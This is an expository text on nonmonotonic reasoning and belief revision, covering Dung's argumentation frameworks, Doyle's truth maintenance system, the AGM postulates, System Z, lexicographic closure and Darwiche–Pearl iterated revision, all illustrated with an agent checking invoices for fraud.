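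Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) reduces the problem to a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which, regardless of what the arguments are about. The ESSLLI summer-school course *Introduction to Non(-)monotonic Logic* (2016) presents the result as a graph in which an argument is *in* if all its attackers are out, *out* if at least one attacker is in, and *undecided* otherwise.

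Take three arguments about one invoice:

- **A:** The bank details match the file, so the invoice is genuine.
- **B:** A caller from the supplier denies sending it, so it is not genuine.
- **C:** The caller could not answer the supplier's security question, so the denial proves nothing.

A and B have opposite conclusions, so each attacks the other. Before C is known, three labellings obey the rule: A in and B out, B in and A out, or both undecided. Once C is known, only one labelling is possible. C is in because nothing attacks it, B is out because C attacks it, and A is in because its only attacker, B, is out.

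Dung's own definitions use sets of arguments. A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member, and it *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A *complete extension* is a conflict-free set containing exactly the arguments it defends. The set {A, C} is complete, but {C} is not, because it defends A without containing it. The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension, and a *preferred* extension is a complete extension that no other complete extension contains. Without C, the grounded extension is empty, while {A} and {B} are both preferred, so the choice is between accepting neither argument and accepting one of them. Dung showed that most major approaches to nonmonotonic reasoning are special cases of this theory.

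The graph leaves out how strong each argument is. If C were only a rumour that the caller was an impostor, it would still defeat B, unless the designer had discarded weak attacks beforehand. Defeating B fully reinstates A, so a criminal who can discredit a warning doesn't need new evidence that the invoice is genuine.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

A program also has to keep these verdicts up to date as information arrives, preferably without repeating all its reasoning. In *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology* (1994), Jon Doyle says he worked out how to do this in 1976. He first called his program a truth maintenance system and later a reason maintenance system, which is a better name because the program has no access to the truth. A separate reasoner draws the inferences and passes each one to the maintenance system, which stores them and works out which conclusions currently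 have support.

Each possible conclusion is a *node*, labelled "in" or "out". "Out" means only that the node lacks support, so "the file has been tampered with" can be out without the agent believing that the file is intact. A *justification* has an *in-list*, an *out-list* and a consequent. It is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and its consequent is a premise.

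The labels must satisfy two principles. *Stability* means that a node is labeled "in" exactly when at least one of its justifications is valid. *Groundedness*, which is also a requirement in default logic, here means that each node labeled "in" is supported by a noncircular argument.

Here is a network of six nodes for one invoice, before and after the security team reports tampering:

| Node | Justification | Before | After |
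|---|---|---|---|
| M: the bank details match the file | Premise | in | in |
| T: the file has been tampered with | None, then premise | out | in |
| G: the invoice is genuine | M in, T out | in | out |
| P: pay the invoice today | G in | in | out |
| S: a contract commits the company to this sum | Premise | in | in |
| F: the cash forecast includes this sum | P in, or S in | in | in |

The withdrawal runs as follows:

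1. The reasoner adds a justification for T with both lists empty, and T comes in.
2. The system follows the recorded links forward from T and finds that G, P and F may be affected. It sets their labels aside.
3. G's justification requires T to be out, so G goes out.
4. P has no other justification, so it goes out too.
5. F loses the support of P but keeps the support of S, so it stays in.

M and S do not depend on T, so the system never examines them. If the report proves to be a false alarm, the reasoner removes T's justification, and the same process restores G and P. The reasoner does not have to infer them again, because their justifications stayed in the record while they were invalid.

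Setting labels aside in step 2 guards against circular support. Suppose the reasoner had also recorded an invoice's presence on today's payment list as a reason to believe it is genuine, assuming that somebody must have checked it. G would then support P, and P would support G. A system that only checked whether each node had a valid justification could leave both in after the original reason had gone, which groundedness rules out.

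Some networks have more than one acceptable labelling. For example, if α is in whenever β is out, and β is in whenever α is out, either node can be in while the other is out. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, explains that the system tries to stay as close as it can to its previous labels. He also reports that if every out-list is empty, updating time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs in the justifications, and usually much more slowly. With nonempty out-lists, the worst-case time in a typical system is exponential.

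### From a contradiction to its assumptions

In the example above, the agent received a report about the file, but often an agent finds only that two of its conclusions cannot both be true. *Dependency-directed backtracking* uses the stored justifications to trace the conflict back to the assumptions that produced it.

Suppose we add two nodes to the network as it was before the report, when T was out. One is a premise D, "the supplier denies sending this invoice", and the other is a node X, whose justification has G and D on its in-list. The system does not represent what its nodes mean, so the reasoner has to declare X a contradiction. G and D are both in, so X comes in, and the backtracker starts.

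The backtracker traces X to G and D, and G to M and the absence of T. It never removes premises, so it leaves D and M alone. G is an *assumption*, because its justification has a nonempty out-list. When a conflict has several assumptions behind it, the backtracker picks one that does not rest on other assumptions. To defeat G, it creates a new justification for a node on G's out-list. In simplified form, M and D now justify T. T comes in, G and P go out, and the contradiction disappears.

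The advantage over undoing the latest choice can be large. If the faulty assumption came first and ten unrelated yes-or-no choices followed it, a program that always revised the latest choice could try all 1,024 combinations of those ten before it reached the fault. The backtracker does not revise those ten choices, because no justification links them to X.

But the agent now believes that somebody has tampered with its supplier file, and its only evidence is that a supplier denied sending an invoice. A clerk at the supplier may have forgotten sending it. The backtracker selected tampering because T was the only node on G's out-list. A designer could add a more general node, such as "something is wrong with this match", much as McCarthy proposed a general category of things that may be wrong with a boat. That would make the diagnosis less specific but more often correct.

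If a contradiction rests entirely on premises and justifications with empty out-lists, the backtracker has no assumption to defeat, so it leaves the contradiction in place. It also does nothing when no contradiction arises, so under the copying fault the network would keep supporting payment until somebody reported the fault.

### Whether to keep reasons at all

Doyle's system follows the *foundations* theory of belief, under which an agent should hold a belief only if it has a satisfactory reason to. Under the rival *coherence* theory, an agent may keep a belief that fits its other beliefs, whatever the belief's origin. Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in his 1986 book *Change in View*. In *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, Harman, Bienkowski, Salem and colleagues (1987) treat conservatism and coherence as the basic principles for changing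 beliefs.

Harman's best argument is that people generally cannot remember how they came by their beliefs. A theory that required them to give up every belief whose justification they had lost would therefore make them abandon most of what they know, as Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book. Harman thinks people shouldn't even try to remember their justifications, because it would fill their minds with information they do not need. He would have them give up a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad. Peter Gärdenfors also argued that, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification, keeping track of them all takes far more effort than it is worth.

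The best argument for keeping a record of reasons comes from undercutting. Suppose the invoice agent believes that 300 account numbers are correct, 280 because they are in the supplier file and 20 because an employee confirmed them by telephone. If the agent learns that someone tampered with the file, it can doubt the 280 and keep the 20, provided it has a record of its reasons. Without one, it has to doubt all 300 or none. Harman's own rule has the same problem, because an agent that has forgotten which beliefs came from the file cannot tell which of them have bad reasons.

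Limited memory is a much weaker objection to keeping reasons for software than for people. Three hundred short notes about where account numbers came from take up almost no space. The burden grows if the agent records every step of every inference, and updating those records can take more work than storing them. Gärdenfors wanted to replace reasons with an ordering of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Doyle replies that if this ordering carries all the information that the reasons did, keeping it current must be roughly as much work. *Harman's hardness arguments* (Millgram 1991) criticizes the general inference that if one method is too hard, the other must be the rational one. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) disputes Harman's principle that one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities.

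Doyle points out that a foundations system can imitate Harman's conservatism by giving each belief an extra justification, which holds as long as nobody has directly challenged the belief. The invoice agent should use these extra justifications sparingly, because a report of tampering challenges the file and not any particular account number, so all 280 numbers would keep theirs.

Feldman proposes a position between the two. He no longer knows how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knows that his beliefs about prominent politicians are usually right and that nobody has corrected him lately. This justifies his belief now, though it is not his original justification. If he believes that it will be sunny for Sunday's picnic but has neither a forecast nor a good record of guessing the weather, that belief is unjustified. An agent could apply this with little overhead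 by storing one reliability estimate for each kind of belief. However, the estimate for "account numbers" would not be enough after the tampering, because it covers both the 280 numbers from the file and the 20 from telephone calls.

In *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994), Alvaro del Val proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about what an agent should store and how it should compute changes. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), Almeida and Casals find that the leading formal theory of belief revision gives little guidance on data structures and algorithms. They look to the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, including Doyle's, for practical methods.

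An agent doesn't need one policy for all its beliefs. Doyle separates recording reasons from having to use them, and describes a later system that uses reasons to revise beliefs only when this seems convenient. It would make sense for the invoice agent to keep full reasons for beliefs that lead to payments, but it could forget why it believes that a supplier's office closes at five.

### What a trained neural network does not record

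A neural network learns by making small adjustments to many numerical weights. Each training example affects many weights, which are also shaped by many other examples. If the invoice agent learned its rule this way, the 1,000 past invoices would have shaped the rule, but the network would have no record of a justification. It would have no node for "the supplier file is accurate" and no out-list on which tampering could appear.

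Suppose the company discovers that an employee mislabelled 50 of the 1,000 invoices. In a truth maintenance system that had recorded the rule's evidence, a programmer could remove those 50 premises and see which conclusions lost their support. With a trained network, the direct method is to retrain it without the 50 invoices and compare the results, which takes little computation for a small model but a great deal for a large one. *Training-data attribution* methods are designed to estimate the outcome without retraining. Even a perfect estimate would be less than a justification, because it would show how much an output depended on certain examples, but not which generalization connected them or what new fact would undercut it.

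A designer can build part of the record outside the network. For each payment, the agent could list the documents and checks it relied on, and a conventional maintenance system could store these as justifications. When someone reports tampering, the system would find every pending payment whose justifications include the supplier file. The record would be useful only if it were accurate, and the network may have based a decision on something it did not list. The record would also cover only individual conclusions. If the network had learned in training to trust any invoice with a familiar layout, no entry would show where that habit came from.

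## Choosing which beliefs to give up

When an agent's beliefs contradict one another, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not identify which. Suppose the invoice agent believes three things about a bill:

- M: the bank details match the supplier file.
- ¬T: nobody has tampered with the file.
- If M and ¬T are both true, then G: the invoice is genuine.

The supplier's finance director then visits the office and proves that her firm never sent the bill, so the agent learns ¬G. It must drop at least one of its three beliefs, and any one would be enough. If the agent misread a digit, it should reread the invoice. If somebody altered the file, it should freeze every payment that relies on the file. The rule may instead be too strong, because a thief with access to the supplier's real account could send a false invoice with the correct number. In that case, the agent should stop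 using the rule.

### The AGM theory

The 1985 theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which logicians call AGM after their initials, states conditions that any rational choice should meet. It represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set* S, which contains every statement that follows from its members. Write Cn(X) for everything that follows from a set X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on a belief set:

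- *Expansion*, S + p, adds p and removes nothing. It equals Cn(S ∪ {p}), which may be contradictory.
- *Contraction*, S ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, S ∗ p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

The *Levi identity* defines revision through the other two: S ∗ p = (S ÷ ¬p) + p. To accept that the invoice is not genuine, the agent first stops believing that it is genuine and then adds the new fact. Revision should satisfy eight postulates, in which ∧ means "and":

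| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | S ∗ p = Cn(S ∗ p) | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ S ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information |
| Inclusion | S ∗ p ⊆ S + p | It adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and p |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ S, then S ∗ p = S + p | If p contradicts nothing, it keeps every old belief |
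| Consistency | S ∗ p is consistent if p is | Only an impossible input leads to contradiction |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, S ∗ p = S ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | S ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (S ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond learning p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ S ∗ p, then (S ∗ p) + q ⊆ S ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the result of learning p, learning both together loses nothing from that result |

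The postulates leave open which of its three beliefs the agent should drop. AGM starts with the largest parts of S that don't imply the unwanted statement. A selection function picks the best of these parts, and the agent keeps what they have in common. Both extreme ways of picking give bad results. If the function always picks a single part, any revision that contradicts the agent's old beliefs leaves the agent with an opinion on every question its language can express, as Doyle points out in *Rational Belief Revision* (1991). If the function always picks all the parts, such a revision leaves the agent with only the new fact and its consequences.

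### Ordering beliefs by entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed choosing which beliefs to give up using *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how valuable they are to the agent. If the agent has to give up "p and q", it drops the less entrenched of the two, or both if they are tied. More generally, a belief q survives the removal of p when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. If q follows from p, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because the agent cannot consistently keep p after giving up q. Orderings of this kind generate exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight postulates.

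If the invoice agent is surer of its reading and its rule than of ¬T, the belief that nobody has tampered with the file, it gives up ¬T. Its remaining beliefs and the new fact then imply T, so it concludes that somebody has tampered with the file. If it is equally sure of ¬T and the rule, it gives up both and believes only that one of them is false. Doyle objects that dropping both is rarely the best choice by the agent's own preferences, since keeping either would usually be better than keeping neither. But dropping both seems right in this case, because the agent has no grounds for alleging tampering or for trusting the rule as before.

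Deciding how to order the beliefs is harder. Gärdenfors suggested that beliefs with great explanatory power, such as laws of nature, should usually outrank single facts. That would strongly protect learned generalizations. A rule that fits 996 of 1,000 past invoices would rank high, and when a fraud turned up, the agent would attribute the conflict to a misread digit or an altered file before it gave up the rule. This is sensible for the first fraud but not for the tenth, so the ordering has to change with experience, and the eight postulates do not specify how.

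Doyle notes that other grounds for preferring one belief to another, such as specificity and recency, each cover only some pairs of beliefs and can conflict. He proved, with methods from the theory of voting, that no way of combining such partial preferences satisfies all the conditions he considers reasonable. A strict ranking of individual beliefs can also give absurd results. In his example, an agent has 1,001 beliefs of almost equal value and must give up either the highest-ranked one or the other thousand. If it follows the ranking strictly, it gives up the thousand to keep one that is barely better.

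### Ranking situations from normal to surprising

In 1988 Adam Grove showed that an ordering of possible situations can produce the same revisions as an ordering of beliefs. The situations that fit everything the agent believes are at the centre, with rings of increasingly surprising situations around them. When the agent learns p, it finds the nearest ring that contains situations where p is true, and believes whatever holds in all of those situations.

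In *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, Camargo (2026) numbers the rings, with 0 for the most plausible situations. One example has two statements, which we can read as "the goods arrived" and "the price is right". Both are true at rank 0, only the first at rank 1, and only the second at rank 2. The agent believes both but is more convinced that the goods arrived. If it learns that at least one statement is false, it moves to rank 1 and concludes that the price is wrong.

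Such a ranking also defines default inference. Write α ⇒ β for "if α, normally β". Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, count α ⇒ β as true when β holds in all the most normal situations where α holds. As Makinson and Gärdenfors found, this amounts to saying that S ∗ α contains β, for a fixed belief set S. The postulates then turn into rules of inference. Success becomes α ⇒ α, and Subexpansion becomes rational monotony:

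If α ⇒ γ, and it is not the case that α ⇒ ¬β, then α ∧ β ⇒ γ.

Cautious monotony applies only when the agent positively expects β:

If α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, then α ∧ β ⇒ γ.

Cautious monotony follows from rational monotony whenever the agent's expectations are consistent, because an agent that expects β then does not expect ¬β. The correspondence is inexact in one respect, since AGM's Consistency postulate rules out a contradictory result for any consistent input, whereas Kraus and colleagues allow the assertion that "I am the Queen of England" normally leads to a contradiction, which amounts to refusing to consider the possibility.

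One argument for cautious monotony is practical. Together with a rule called Cut, cautious monotony guarantees that an agent's beliefs stay the same when it learns something it already expected, which saves a great deal of updating.

Reiter's default logic can violate cautious monotony. For example, suppose a reasoner has two defaults, "assume x" and "if x or y, assume not x". Without any facts, the only extension contains x, and therefore "x or y". Adding "x or y" as a fact means the second default can apply first, creating a second extension that contains "not x". A sceptical reasoner thus loses its belief in x because it learned something it already believed.

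Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, argue that every reasonable system should obey rational monotony as well, and prove that the systems that obey it are exactly those that a ranking can generate. In Stalnaker's counterexample, someone believes that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French, and then learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. She still thinks Satie was French, but for all she believes, Verdi and Satie may have been compatriots too. If she learns that they were, rational monotony requires her to keep believing that Satie was French, and so to conclude that all three were French. Yet all three could just as well have been Italian. An agent that follows a ranking can therefore keep a belief that it would do better to suspend.

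### Computing the ranking from the rules

In the examples so far, somebody had to supply the ranking. In 1990 Judea Pearl published System Z, which computes one from the defaults themselves. A list of rules *tolerates* a rule if there is a possible situation in which the rule applies and holds, and in which no rule on the list is broken. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find every rule that the whole list tolerates and put it at level 0.
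2. Remove those rules, and put every rule that the remaining list tolerates at level 1.
3. Continue until no rules are left. If the remaining list tolerates none of its rules, the rules are incompatible and the designer has to correct them.
4. Give rank 0 to each situation that breaks no rule. The rank of any other situation is one more than the highest level among the rules it breaks.

This example covers only invoices from known suppliers. Under the payment rule, the agent normally pays without checking (P). Under the caution rule, it normally does not if the bank details have changed (B). The list tolerates the payment rule because the agent can pay an invoice with unchanged details without breaking either rule. It does not tolerate the caution rule because, when the details have changed, obeying that rule means breaking the payment rule. The payment rule therefore goes to level 0 and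 the caution rule to level 1.

| Bank details | Action | Rule broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Pay unchecked | None | 0 |
| Unchanged | Check first | Payment rule | 1 |
| Changed | Check first | Payment rule | 1 |
| Changed | Pay unchecked | Caution rule | 2 |

Before looking at the bank details, the agent expects them to be unchanged and plans to pay. If it learns B, only the last two rows remain possible, and in the more normal of the two, the agent checks first. The agent therefore follows the narrower rule, although nobody gave it priority.

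Lehmann and Magidor's *rational closure* gives the same conclusions. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) explains that the method gives as many situations as possible the highest plausibility the rules allow. This always yields a single ranking, so the agent never has to choose between extensions. In the Nixon example, both rules are at level 0, the two possibilities have the same rank, and the agent concludes nothing about his pacifism. Finding the ranking also takes less computation than finding extensions. With thirty rules, System Z needs at most 465 tolerance tests, each an ordinary consistency check.

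### The drowning problem

Now add a third rule, that payment is normally due within thirty days. It belongs at level 0 with the payment rule. When the bank details have changed, there are four possibilities:

| Action | Due within thirty days? | Rules broken | System Z rank | Broken at level 1 | Broken at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | Yes | Payment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check first | No | Payment, due date | 1 | 0 | 2 |
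| Pay unchecked | Yes | Caution | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pay unchecked | No | Caution, due date | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows have the same rank, so the agent can no longer conclude when payment is due. The rank depends only on the highest level among the broken rules. Since the invoice already breaks one rule at level 0, breaking another there makes no difference. So when an invoice is exceptional in one respect, every other default at that level stops applying to it. Logicians call this the *drowning problem*. It also stops a reasoner that learns that Tweety is a penguin from concluding that she has wings.

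The *lexicographic closure* fixes this by comparing situations by the number of rules they break at the highest level, and settling ties by the number they break at the next level down. In the table, the first row is now preferred to the second because it breaks one rule rather than two, so the agent checks the invoice and still expects payment to be due within thirty days. The method's conclusions still obey rational monotony. *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) says the method lets a class inherit as many properties of more general classes as possible, with preference for the more specific ones. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Benferhat and colleagues in 1993 and Lehmann in 1995 proposed the method independently.

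Whether drowning is an error depends partly on what a default means. Lehmann's *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* distinguishes two readings. On the *prototypical* reading, "birds fly" means that typical birds fly, so it gives no information about a bird that is already atypical. On the *presumptive* reading, it means that we should presume any bird flies unless there is evidence against it. Lehmann considers rational closure correct for the prototypical reading and lexicographic closure correct for the presumptive one.

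Suppose an agent presumes that each of two suppliers' accounts is safe, then learns that at least one is compromised. On the prototypical reading it concludes nothing more about either account, but on the presumptive reading it concludes that exactly one is compromised, because that breaks the fewest defaults. Yet if the same criminals could reach both accounts, the compromise of one is evidence that the other is compromised too. Counting broken defaults treats each failure as independent, which is often wrong when the rules share an assumption. The count also depends on how the rules are written, since splitting one rule into two can double its weight.

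A different exception shows the advantage of drowning. Suppose the agent has also learned that invoices normally come from the email address on file, but a bill with unchanged bank details arrives from a different address. The bill breaks a level-0 rule whatever the agent does. Under System Z, paying and checking both have rank 1, so the agent no longer concludes that it should pay. Under the lexicographic closure, paying breaks one rule and checking breaks two, so the agent pays. Drowning serves as a crude warning here, because one broken expectation about an invoice makes the agent stop relying on the others.

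The alarm also responds to irrelevant exceptions. If the agent had a rule about paper size, an invoice on unusual paper would stop the payment too. An agent could avoid many of these false alarms if it knew which expectations are relevant to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on non-monotonic logic, Pelletier and Elio have argued that people use explanatory connections to judge relevance. Fraud would explain both a strange email address and a false bill, but it has little to do with paper size. Since neither System Z nor the lexicographic closure represents such connections, a designer could use both methods, letting the agent rely on lexicographic conclusions for bookkeeping but requiring a System Z conclusion before any money leaves the company.

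### Being wrong and being out of date

A belief can be wrong because it was always false or because the world has changed. Theorists usually call correcting the first kind of error *revision* and correcting the second *update*, a distinction that Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon formalized. Revision and update can give different results for the same sentence.

In a standard example, an agent initially knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If it later learns that there was a book on the table at that time, it should conclude that there was no magazine. If it instead learns that somebody has since put a book there, it should not rule out the magazine, because the magazine may still be there.

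Revision keeps the old possibilities in which the new sentence is true. Of the two possibilities, "book only" and "magazine only", it keeps only the first. Update instead changes each old possibility as little as it can to make the sentence true. "Book only" stays as it is, and "magazine only" becomes "book and magazine". The agent now believes that there is a book but has no opinion about the magazine. This breaks the Vacuity postulate, because the agent has lost a belief even though the new sentence contradicted none of its beliefs.

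For the invoice agent, the corresponding sentence might be "this supplier's account number is not the one on file". If the number was wrong from the start, earlier payments may have gone to a stranger, and other numbers from the same source are doubtful. If the supplier changed banks last week, the earlier payments were correct and the agent only has to change one entry. The agent can't tell from the sentence alone which of these happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief revision, Katsuno and Mendelzon's remedy is to attach a time to each statement. The agent would then store "the number was correct in March" instead of just "the number is correct".

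Learned rules would benefit from the same treatment. If criminals broke into the supplier file last Tuesday, the 1,000 past invoices are still good evidence about invoices before Tuesday but a poor guide to later ones. If the invoices were instead unrepresentative by chance from the start, an agent that always treats failures as updates, or signs that the world has changed, will not re-examine its past decisions.

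### Is minimal change the right aim?

AGM's guiding idea is that an agent should give up beliefs only when it has to, and then as few as possible. This is appealing for a learner because its beliefs took effort to acquire and most are still useful after one fails.

The postulates do not enforce this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief revision points out that an agent can satisfy them while discarding all its beliefs whenever new information contradicts any of them. An agent that found one wrong telephone number and then forgot every supplier would not break any AGM rule. Rohit Parikh and others have therefore added a condition of relevance. They divide the agent's beliefs into parts that share no basic vocabulary, and allow new information to change only the parts it concerns.

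The relevance condition prevents the absurd case but can also prevent sensible caution. Suppose an agent's only relevant beliefs are that each of the 280 account numbers in the supplier file is correct, and it learns that a particular one is wrong. The 280 beliefs have no basic vocabulary in common, so the condition requires the agent to keep the other 279. A clerk would want to know how the wrong number got into the file before using any of the rest.

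Doyle argues that the reasons for keeping beliefs are economic rather than logical, because beliefs are useful for action and take resources to acquire. Economic reasons can also favour giving beliefs up. He proves that if an agent always prefers believing more to believing less, choosing the outcomes it most prefers will satisfy the AGM postulates for contraction. Without that preference, its choices can violate most of the postulates, including the requirement to leave beliefs alone when nothing needs removing. He gives examples of knowledge that leaves people worse off, such as learning of an employer's crimes without enough evidence to act on them.

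Suppose it costs $10 to confirm an account number by telephone, and a payment to the wrong account loses $5,000. By the economic argument, confirming a number is worthwhile once the probability that it is wrong exceeds 0.2 percent. Finding one altered number could easily raise the probability for the others above that level, even though the discovery is consistent with the others being correct. AGM doesn't use these figures, but a designer can get the same caution by adjusting the ranking. If the designer ranks a file with many altered numbers as no more surprising than a file with one, an agent that finds one altered number will stop believing the others. Minimal change is compatible with safety when the ranking reflects which failures tend to occur together.

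"Minimal" also has more than one meaning. Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, distinguishes retracting beliefs from adding them, and shows that doing less of one often means doing more of the other. He imagines a scientist whose only relevant belief is that if the AI program SOAR is not intelligent, then no machine is. She then learns that SOAR is not intelligent. She can keep her conditional belief and conclude that no machine is intelligent, which adds another belief, or drop it and conclude nothing about other machines, which retracts one. Schulte counts both as minimal, since neither is better in both respects. AGM allows only the first, because Vacuity requires her to keep all her beliefs when new information contradicts none of them.

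Vacuity causes a worse problem with undercutting defeaters. Suppose the invoice agent believes a bill is genuine because its details match the file, and has no opinion about whether the file has been tampered with. It then learns that it has. This contradicts none of the agent's beliefs, so Vacuity requires it to keep believing the bill is genuine. Rational monotony has the same effect, because it lets only news the agent expected to be false remove a conclusion. Doyle's truth maintenance system would withdraw the conclusion even if the agent never had a view about tampering. An AGM agent can do so only if it already believed the file was intact, so the designer has to turn each background assumption into an explicit belief.

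### When to refuse new information

The Success postulate requires an agent to believe whatever it takes as input. If the invoice agent treated every incoming email as input, a thief could write "our account number has changed" and the agent would have to believe it. One reply is that the input should be "an email claims that the number has changed", and the agent may or may not infer from this that the claim is true. Whether the thief succeeds then depends on the rules for that inference.

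Theories of *non-prioritized revision* drop Success instead. In *semi-revision*, the agent accepts a contradictory input only if the input has more value than the beliefs it contradicts. *Selective revision* lets the agent accept part of the input, for example that the supplier has changed banks but not that the new number is correct. In Makinson's *screened revision*, the agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs.

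Core beliefs are safe only if they are well chosen. If the agent's core included "the supplier file is accurate", the agent would reject a true report of tampering as well as a thief's lies. A restriction on action is better, such as "an unconfirmed change of details never authorizes a payment", because it remains sound even if the agent is wrong about the file.

Almeida and Casals note another oddity of AGM. New information overrides even the most entrenched beliefs, but it loses this priority once the agent has accepted it. If an honest supplier warns the agent about a fraud and the thief then denies it, the agent believes the thief only because the denial came later.

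### Getting old beliefs back

AGM also has postulates for contraction, and the most disputed is *Recovery*: S ⊆ (S ÷ p) + p. If an agent gives up p and then accepts it again, all its original beliefs return. This is right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. It fails for someone who read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. He learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child at all. A reliable source then tells him that she did have a child. Recovery would bring back his beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, although his only evidence for them was the novel.

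The same pattern is dangerous for the invoice agent. Suppose it learned an account number from the supplier file and, after a report of tampering, stops believing even that the supplier has an account. When it later learns that the supplier does have one, Recovery requires it to believe the number from the corrupted file again.

A defender of AGM can reply that Recovery makes no difference to revision. To satisfy Recovery when it gives up ¬p, the agent has to keep the statement "if ¬p, then q" for each belief q that it loses. This statement is equivalent to "p or q", which follows from p, so the retained statements add nothing once the agent adds p, as the Levi identity requires. However, a cautious agent often has to give up a belief without replacing it, and for this it needs contraction alone.

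Replacing Recovery has proved difficult. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an alternative, *severe withdrawal*, but it creates links between unrelated beliefs. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other too. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker substitute for Recovery has won wide acceptance.

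Much of the difficulty in choosing which beliefs to give up comes from treating beliefs as a logically closed set, one that contains everything that follows from its members. Such a set is infinite, and it gives a belief learned from a document the same standing as "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", which the agent believes only because it believes Shakespeare did. Isaac Levi defended closure by reading the set as what an agent is committed to believing, rather than what it actually has in mind. This answers the objection that nobody could work out every consequence of their beliefs, but a program still has to store and change something finite.

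A *belief base* contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently, and the agent's other beliefs follow from these. When the agent gives up a basic belief, it also loses any beliefs that depended on that one alone, and they do not return automatically. If the invoice agent's base includes the supplier's account number, the agent cannot give up the belief that the supplier has an account without giving up the number too. If it later hears that the supplier has an account, it adds only that statement to the base and does not regain the number, so recovery fails, as it should.

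Two bases can have the same consequences but change differently when new information arrives. In one example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. A designer has to decide which statements are basic, because this affects what the agent later gives up.

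Belief bases also make contradictions easier to repair. Since everything follows from a contradiction, all contradictory belief sets are identical, and an agent that has one can no longer tell which of its beliefs were worth keeping. A contradictory base still contains the statements that conflict. The invoice agent can record both the supplier's denial and its earlier conclusion, then look for the source of the conflict before deciding what to remove.

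## Repeated revision and whether it reaches the truth

The AGM postulates govern a single change of belief and do not specify how an agent's ordering of situations should change between reports. The invoice agent could trust the supplier file more than its own reading of an invoice on Monday, do the opposite on Tuesday for no reason, and satisfy every postulate on both days. A learner takes in thousands of reports, so this gap affects most of what it comes to believe.

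Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of the theory requires any two agents with the same beliefs to react to a report in the same way. An agent that had confirmed an account number ten times would then give it up as readily as one that had read it once. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) describes how Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl avoided this in the 1990s by defining revision as an operation on an agent's *belief state* rather than its *belief set*. The belief set contains what the agent believes, and the belief state also contains the ordering that guides later changes.

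### What one report may do to the ordering

Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates to those of AGM. In the table, μ is the first report to arrive and β is the next.

| Postulate | Requirement | Effect of μ on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If β implies μ, learning μ and then β leads to the same beliefs as learning β alone | Situations where μ is true keep their order among themselves |
| C2 | If β contradicts μ, learning μ and then β leads to the same beliefs as learning β alone | Situations where μ is false keep their order among themselves |
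| C3 | If learning β would make the agent believe μ, it still does so after the agent has learned μ | A μ-situation that was more plausible than a situation without μ stays more plausible |
| C4 | If learning β would not make the agent reject μ, it still does not after the agent has learned μ | A μ-situation that was at least as plausible as a situation without μ stays at least as plausible |

In short, a report may promote situations where it is true over situations where it is false, and it may change nothing else.

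Almost everyone accepts C1, but C2 is disputed. In a counterexample by Konieczny and Pérez, an engineer who knows nothing about a circuit is told that its adder and multiplier both work. Someone then tells her that the adder is broken. She has no reason to doubt the multiplier, but C2 requires her to believe only what she would have believed without the first report, so she has to stop believing that the multiplier works.

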